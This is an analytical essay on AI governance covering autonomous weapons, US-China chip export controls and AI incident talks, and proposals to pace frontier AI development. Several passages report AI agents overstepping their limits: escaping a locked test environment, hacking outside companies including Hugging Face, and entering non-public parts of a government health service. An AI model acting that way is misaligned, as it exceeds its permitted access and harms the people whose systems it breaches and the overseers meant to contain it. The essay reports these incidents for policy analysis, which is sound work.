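Nobody outside the armies involved knows how often machines already choose human targets. ABC News reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places but are not yet widely used. Much of the weaponry armies use in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza is semi-autonomous, so AI helps find or follow a target and a person approves the attack. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that the drones had chosen their targets alone. The same drone can often operate with or without human control, so its wreckage may not show which mode it was in.

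Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, along with new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he drew the lesson from Ukraine that armies need a system which "maximizes the ability to adapt".

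Nine days after the Geneva decision, the project's leaders set out a timetable, which Vincent describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October 2027. They note that the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation they want.

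The command's name can mislead, because its approved mission is to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, and these include drones with human pilots. Its creation therefore does not prove that the United States will let machines decide whom to kill. But the command should be running before the Geneva talks are due to end. By then more officers and manufacturers will depend on autonomous weapons, and the American government will probably find it harder to accept strict limits on them.

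### Earlier bans made under rivalry

Competing states have banned weapons before. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, although a Chinese company was already marketing one and the United States had been developing its own. The members gave up little, because armies had other ways to disable soldiers. The ban, which has held so far, covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so laser rangefinders stayed legal even though they can injure eyes.

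Landmines were more useful, and CCW members agreed to only weak restrictions on them in 1996. Canada then invited willing governments to write a treaty outside the CCW, and 122 states signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the legal trade in them almost stopped. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which borders all five and had already used mines heavily in Ukraine. This is unusually good evidence that competition can undo a commitment.

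President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and the United States already had nuclear weapons. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union secretly violated it, and this almost came to light in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and other governments could not disprove this because they had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

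| | Military value | Definition | Public revulsion | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinding lasers** | Low | Clear, based on design | Strong | No inspections, but injuries would reveal use |
| **Landmines** | Moderate, and higher beside a hostile neighbour | Clear | Strong | Reports on stockpiles, and mines remain in the ground |
| **Biological weapons** | Low for a nuclear power | Based on purpose | Very strong | None |
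| **Autonomous weapons** | High and rising | Agreed in September 2026, but only as a working definition | Considerable, but it weakens when rivals arm | Very difficult |

Military value is the biggest obstacle to a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies gave up almost nothing when blinding lasers were banned, but autonomy could offer them faster defence, protection against jamming and fewer soldiers at risk. Its value is lower in weapons that target people directly, so a ban limited to those would have a better chance.

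The definition is now less of a problem, but it covers many weapons that armies already value, which gives them more reason to oppose a ban. Its advantage is that a rule based on capability is harder to evade than the "specifically designed" test for lasers. Negotiators could keep the broad definition and strictly prohibit only some of the weapons it covers, as the ICRC proposes.

An Ipsos survey of 28 countries in late 2020 found that 61 percent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons. But in survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop them after reading that other countries were doing so. Landmine campaigners could show the public thousands of people who had lost limbs, but it is much harder to show that a victim died because a machine, rather than a pilot, made the decision.

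Verification looks harder than for any of the earlier weapons. The difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that does not may be a few lines of software, which its owner can change after inspectors leave. Armies could keep tamper-proof records of who approved each attack, but they would have to show those records to an enemy or to someone both sides trust. The Soviet breach is a warning, because a state that suspected its rival of cheating could not check and would have a strong military reason to cheat as well.

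The states that want a treaty could still write one without Russia and the United States, as Canada and its partners did for landmines. Russia has said that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive. Such a treaty would bind only its members, and the 2025 withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that members bordering a hostile non-member would be the first to leave. It might still discourage manufacturers in member states from selling the weapons and make using them more embarrassing for non-members.

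## Export controls and safety talks between the United States and China

On 19 November 2026, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the agreement the next day, hours before the Geneva talks on much the same subject ended without a commitment to binding rules. On the day the presidents met, an American rule took effect that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. The two governments have been discussing the dangers of AI while restricting trade in it, and the restrictions are far more detailed than anything the talks have produced.

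### American limits on chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the best ones to China. It argued that China could use them to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

The rule scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. But the rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the department dropped the data-exchange condition, and Nvidia designed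 the H20, which scored 2,368.

| | What the US government did | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Required licences for chips with high speed and fast data exchange | A800 and H800, with slower data exchange |
| **October 2023** | Required licences for fast chips whatever their data exchange | H20, with much lower speed |
| **April 2025** | Required licences for the H20 | Weaker chips, and rented chips abroad |
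| **August 2025** | Allowed H20 sales for 15 percent of the revenue | H20 |
| **December 2025** | Agreed to allow H200 sales for a 25 percent share | H200, with a score of about 15,800 |
| **November 2026** | Required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | H200, but less rented computing power |

Supporters of the H20 and H200 sales, including Nvidia, warned that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei. Competition with Huawei therefore helped to loosen the controls, though the US government also wanted the revenue and a calmer trade relationship. It was charging money to relax a limit that it justified partly by human rights. It has also used controls in trade bargaining. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that a 2025 deal delayed until November 2026 an export rule aimed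 at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms. Trading controls away gives China less reason to believe that they are about safety.

Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent says this is because China is trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind.

The effect on Chinese laboratories is hard to isolate, because nobody knows what they would have built without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained in 2024 that chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money. Yet that year DeepSeek trained a strong model on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses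 all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Going from six months between releases to twelve would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six. That would put the company another three months behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release date as before.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of its own AI. The draft controls cover 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that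 one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

These controls would do little to slow American laboratories, which are ahead and do not depend on Chinese models. They might matter more to other countries that want to run Chinese models on their own computers. China has stronger leverage in raw materials. In 2025 it cut the supply of rare earths to the United States in response to American tariffs (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

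### How to measure the gap

Epoch AI arrived at its estimate of four months by combining the results of many tests into one capability score, adjusted for each test's difficulty, and then measuring how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one. Because this compares open models with closed ones, it only roughly measures the gap between China and the United States. When Epoch AI compared the two countries directly for 2023 to 2025, it found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with individual lags of four to fourteen months.

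China Daily's 3 percent figure is a difference in performance, which is easy to misread. An American model and a Chinese one might score 97 and 94 on an easy test but 60 and 30 on a harder one, and the Chinese developer might need a year to catch up.

Release dates can also understate the gap. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases a comparable model as soon as it is ready, a four-month gap between the releases means the American company was seven months ahead.

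### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

Presidents Biden and Xi made the first notable agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guerra (2025) calls this a "modest but significant entry point" for wider arms control. It was modest because neither leader had an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. The statement also left out the systems that warn a leader of an attack, although a false alarm from an AI could be just as dangerous. Sixteen days later the United States restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the next day China banned exports of several key minerals to the United States.

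Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Officials held the first of these talks in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The Washington summit followed on 24 and 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of the eight. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

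The White House fact sheet has almost the same wording as the Chinese text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The main difference is that the American version refers to "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for systems far beyond human ability. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports a polite Chinese response, but China kept "AI" in its own text.

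### What the channel leaves out

Neither of the two passages on AI limits development or provides for inspections. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not disclosed who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

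EconoTimes also reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the United States would have had to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, and China would have had to decide whether to believe that it was an accident.

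In an invented example, an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network by mistake. If the United States stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that China retaliates and causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 10. A warning causes a loss of 5 through embarrassment and disclosed secrets, but removes the risk of retaliation if China believes it. The United States should therefore send the warning if China is more than 50 percent likely to believe it.

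Officials have good reason to meet before a crisis. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modeled partly on the two countries' consultations about military encounters at sea. Such meetings can be fragile. China cancelled the maritime consultations in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. This should make the channel easier to accept, but either government could then stay silent whenever a warning would be embarrassing.

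### Trump's refusal and the Shenzhen meeting

Even at the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Within a week of the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October. He also announced the White House Accord, which includes no Chinese company. His remark about leadership is unusually direct evidence that competition can prevent a commitment, because it is the decision-maker's own stated reason. He had promised China only talks and a channel, so the remark is not evidence that he broke a promise.

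The talks continued anyway. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks include no commitment to slow development.

The agreement that Bessent described after Shenzhen may be more important, but its content is uncertain. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. Under the second version, an officer could approve an offensive and leave drones to choose each person they kill. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. The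 Trump administration had an opportunity to put the broader version into a treaty in Geneva that same night, but it helped to block one.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Rivalry with a few shared interests

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each player prefers mutual restraint to a race. The American government has not shown that preference. Shortly before the Washington summit, Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Someone who believes this, and expects to win, would see a joint pause as a loss. A government in a stag hunt would want evidence that its rival was holding back, but Trump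 rejected wider cooperation because he wanted to keep the lead.

Xi's appeals for human control suggest more interest in restraint, but he gives up nothing by making them, and a government in any of these games might do the same. Researchers also disagree about whether China is racing towards AGI at all.

The two governments therefore behave most like plain rivals with a few shared interests. Both gain from preventing an accidental war or an AI-assisted terrorist attack, and they can set up a channel for talks without giving up their places in the race. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. This could change if leaders came to fear AI more, as it does in some formal models of a race between two states.

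### Whether controls buy time

Supporters of chip controls, such as Amodei, argue that a longer American lead gives developers time to make their systems safe and keeps powerful AI away from an authoritarian government. But the lead makes AI safer only if developers use it to slow down, and the record suggests that no one has used all the time gained from the controls for safety. Trump has tried to preserve the lead by avoiding guardrails, and the longest pause that OpenAI announced in 2026 lasted about two weeks.

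Critics reply that controls deepen distrust and push China to become independent. China cannot tell whether the United States wants a lead for safety or for domination, which is the security dilemma. If China learns to make its own advanced chips, the United States will also lose its ability to slow Chinese laboratories in a crisis or to offer chips in return for inspections. The critics can point to China's reluctance to buy the H200 chip as a sign that it is seeking independence. However, China was already spending heavily on its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls, so the controls probably sped up that effort but did not cause it.

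Controls and cooperation can coexist, since the two leaders agreed on the incident channel while the chip controls were in force. The controls might give China a reason to negotiate, but they would work better as an incentive if the United States said what China would have to do to have them lifted. Neither the October 2022 rule nor the summit texts set such a condition.

### What the two policies do for people

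Some American controls aim to protect people from surveillance. In 2019 the United States blacklisted 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition company SenseTime, for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The same year, Human Rights Watch found that a police system in the region flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours.

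Limits on the most advanced chips are a poor tool against this kind of repression. Recognising faces takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, and the police in Xinjiang had their system years before the 2022 rule. The limits might do more against newer methods, such as using a large model to read everyone's messages, because that would require many chips running all the time.

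China's domestic rules protect people from companies more than from the state. Since June 2025 a business generally may not make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity, but the police still run vast camera networks. The United States has stronger courts and a freer press, but its government can still buy data without a warrant, a practice Anthropic objected to.

Companies in both countries export surveillance technology. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found Chinese suppliers in 63 countries and American ones in 32. The United States has restricted some of this trade, and in 2021 it blacklisted the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. But as with the companies' refusals, American restrictions protect people abroad much better if China adopts them too.

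The AI passages in the September texts do not mention surveillance or human rights. Both governments endorse the principle of "human control", which forbids a machine to act without a person in charge, but a police force can comply with it while using AI to track dissidents. Negotiators may have reached agreement partly because the principle requires neither government to change how it treats its own citizens.

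## Attempts to restrain all frontier companies at once

According to the erosion argument, commitments weaken unless a limit binds all competitors at once. Campaigners, governments and the companies have tried to create such a limit since 2023. By early December 2026 they had produced open letters, voluntary pledges and draft laws, but no American law limited how fast a company could develop AI.

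### The 2023 letter and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Within four months of the letter, Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, to compete with the existing laboratories.

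Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then had little ability to deceive people or act as agents, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. But a pause in 2023 could also have given legislators time, which they still lack.

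In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made stronger written commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below the framework's thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The commitments amounted to a conditional pause that also covered some Chinese developers, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could punish a breach.

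By the end of 2025, the testing organisation METR had counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored those 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without prompt details of its safety tests. Google denied the accusation. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own general duty to pause despite the Seoul promise.

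### Calls from inside the companies

In 2026 the companies' own models gave them new reasons to want a limit. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, and became the first frontier laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face.

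A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Almost half of the first day's signatories worked at Anthropic, so the total is better evidence of opinion there than at its rivals.

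The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's endorsement, which says the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A company could agree with that without slowing down. The request still mattered because rivals who want to slow down together first need a way to check on each other.

On 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed,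 and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sam Altman agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Their support required little of them, because the only firm commitment in the essay was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators.

### The November plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block a training run or a release. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop the next. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because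 authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The wait would limit how often AI could improve itself. If each model helps to build its successor, a 60-day wait allows at most about six such steps a year and a 90-day wait about four. How much time each step loses depends on the new model. If it would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does, a company that waits *w* days falls behind by

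*w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days,

provided that the next model takes longer than the wait to build. When *k* is 2, waiting 60 to 90 days costs 30 to 45 days. When *k* is 1.2, it costs only 10 to 15. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI was speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks a slowdown matters.

Anthropic adopted its own wait of only 14 days, while the proposed legal wait is four to six times as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the race and to pressure from investors. If competition explains the difference, it is a rare measure of how much less a company will do alone than it says it would accept if every company had to do the same. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

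Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It says the delay freed staff for security work and that they fixed more than 18,000 issues. Its shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. Investors did not appear to panic about the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

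Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a different proposal the same day, for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Each laboratory would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. A threshold holds until the evidence is good enough, whereas a waiting period ends on schedule even if the model is still unsafe. But thresholds are harder to check, and nobody has agreed how to measure either the intelligence or the safeguards.

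### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker than Amodei's plan. President Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

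1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including any help it could give with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

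The outer layers address a real weakness, because executives would find independent directors harder to ignore than employees. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

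But the accord has no penalties. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and in Gan's model, audits alone do not slow a race.

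Little has visibly happened under the accord so far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR published findings the next month. But Amodei had promised to use outside evaluators 17 days before the accord, so Anthropic would probably have done this anyway. A better test of the accord is whether the companies that made no such promise meet the deadline.

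### Three proposals in Congress

In early December, Congress had before it three serious proposals on frontier AI and had passed none. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who proposed it** | Representative Lori Trahan, revising a bipartisan House bill | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
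| **Stage** | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| **Whom it binds** | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size in the July version | Developers of advanced models | Developers of advanced models, with government evaluators inside the companies |
| **What the government could stop** | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding safety standards | The release of any advanced model without approval | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities above a set pace |

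Only the SAFE AI draft deals directly with speed. The MONITOR Act's licence applies to releases, but companies use their models internally before releasing them, and recursive self-improvement happens during this internal use. A company without a licence might lose sales but still use the model to build a stronger one. Amodei's proposed power to block training would close this gap.

The SAFE AI draft instead has a timing problem, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, but Amodei expects a dangerous swarm to become possible by September 2027.

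None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from the original FRONTIER Act of July, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Even if the chief executives all want a slower race, antitrust law makes it hard for them to arrange one without Congress, because it exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. According to an article in Lawfare, one market leader has said that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Executives who make them can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times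 their losses.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements to develop a technology more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would have reduced air pollution, and they settled the case.

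*Coordinated Pausing*, from the research institute GovAI, describes four ways to make developers pause when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause together. In the third, they hire the same auditor and all pause if any one model fails. In the fourth, the law requires tests and pauses. The antitrust risk is greatest when developers make an agreement with each other, as in the second and third. When the law requires a pause, developers are obeying the government, so they need no antitrust exemption.

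Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter companies from more modest cooperation, such as testing models jointly, pooling resources or sharing information about dangers, even when this would clearly be beneficial.

Existing exceptions to antitrust law cover only part of the problem. Competitors may lobby together for a law. A 1984 statute reduces the damages they risk when they do research together, but a pause is not research. The Justice Department can say in advance that it does not intend to sue, but customers and state governments still could. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims, though nobody has tested this on a slowdown in AI.

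A dependable exemption would therefore have to come from Congress, cover agreements about pace, and block private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones. To keep companies from using it as cover for a cartel, Congress could require an official to approve and supervise each agreement, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and set a date for the exemption to expire. Companies that operate in Europe would still have to satisfy European competition law.

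### Capture, China and cheating

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies get rules written to suit themselves. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. For example, a hypothetical $20 million audit would take 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 40 percent for one that earns $50 million.

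Legislators can answer much of this by exempting small developers, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to do by varying duties with size. The drawback is that small models that anyone can download and alter may have few safeguards. A speed limit, unlike an audit, could also let companies further behind catch up if it applied only to the most capable models, which would hardly protect the leaders.

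The better evidence of capture comes from a weak bill rather than a strict one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei took a tougher line six weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking only protection would have little reason to ask for that, but the October draft is a good reason to judge Anthropic by the legislation it supports.

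The objection about China depends on how long a rule would delay new models. If a 60-to-90-day wait delays each new model by 30 to 45 days, as it does when *k* is 2, a four-month lead would last three or four models, assuming Chinese laboratories did not slow down at all. They might slow down somewhat, since part of their progress comes from American models and chips. Amodei would also tighten export controls, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The lead may be large enough for a short wait, but it would not justify an open-ended one. Amodei also welcomes the incident channel with China, but it does not limit Chinese development.

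A rule that companies can secretly break might be worse than none, because only the honest ones would slow down. This is the main argument for placing evaluators inside the laboratories. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station in banks. An evaluator with access to a company's computer logs could check whether a new model was writing code for its successor during the waiting period. Borderline cases, such as an engineer asking the new model for advice, would be harder to judge. If the company chose the evaluator and could dismiss them, the evaluator would also have a reason not to look too closely, so a public body should at least approve the appointment.

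### Whether a speed limit would protect dignity

Most of this agenda is about preventing catastrophe. The dangers listed in the accord's first layer are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that break into other systems. None of Amodei's five principles is specifically about surveillance, employment or decisions that people cannot appeal, although his June essay proposed limits on autonomous weapons and on government purchases of personal data. The policy framework Anthropic published that month left consumer protection and child safety to the states.

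The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm third parties. This would help a hospital if an AI agent broke into its network by mistake, but not people harmed by a system that works as intended.

A slower race would still reduce the risk that developers impose on people who never agreed to it, if the developers used the time for safety. It would also help workers, who have more chance to retrain if their occupation disappears over six years rather than two. Amodei adds that society needs time to deliberate about how to use AI. The European Union's experience is discouraging, since it passed rules on hiring and credit and then used extra time to postpone them.

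A limit on the speed of frontier development would do almost nothing about abuses that existing models already make possible. A government could freeze development and still use today's models to read its citizens' messages. Only a common rule on how models are used would prevent that.

A speed limit could make it harder for a company to refuse surveillance work. Whoever can block a company's next model has great power over the company, and the US government has already tried to cut Anthropic off from federal customers after such a refusal. An official who grants licences could apply the same pressure more quietly, by delaying approval with further safety questions. A law that gave the government this power would need to list the only grounds for refusing a licence, require written reasons, and let the company appeal quickly to a court.
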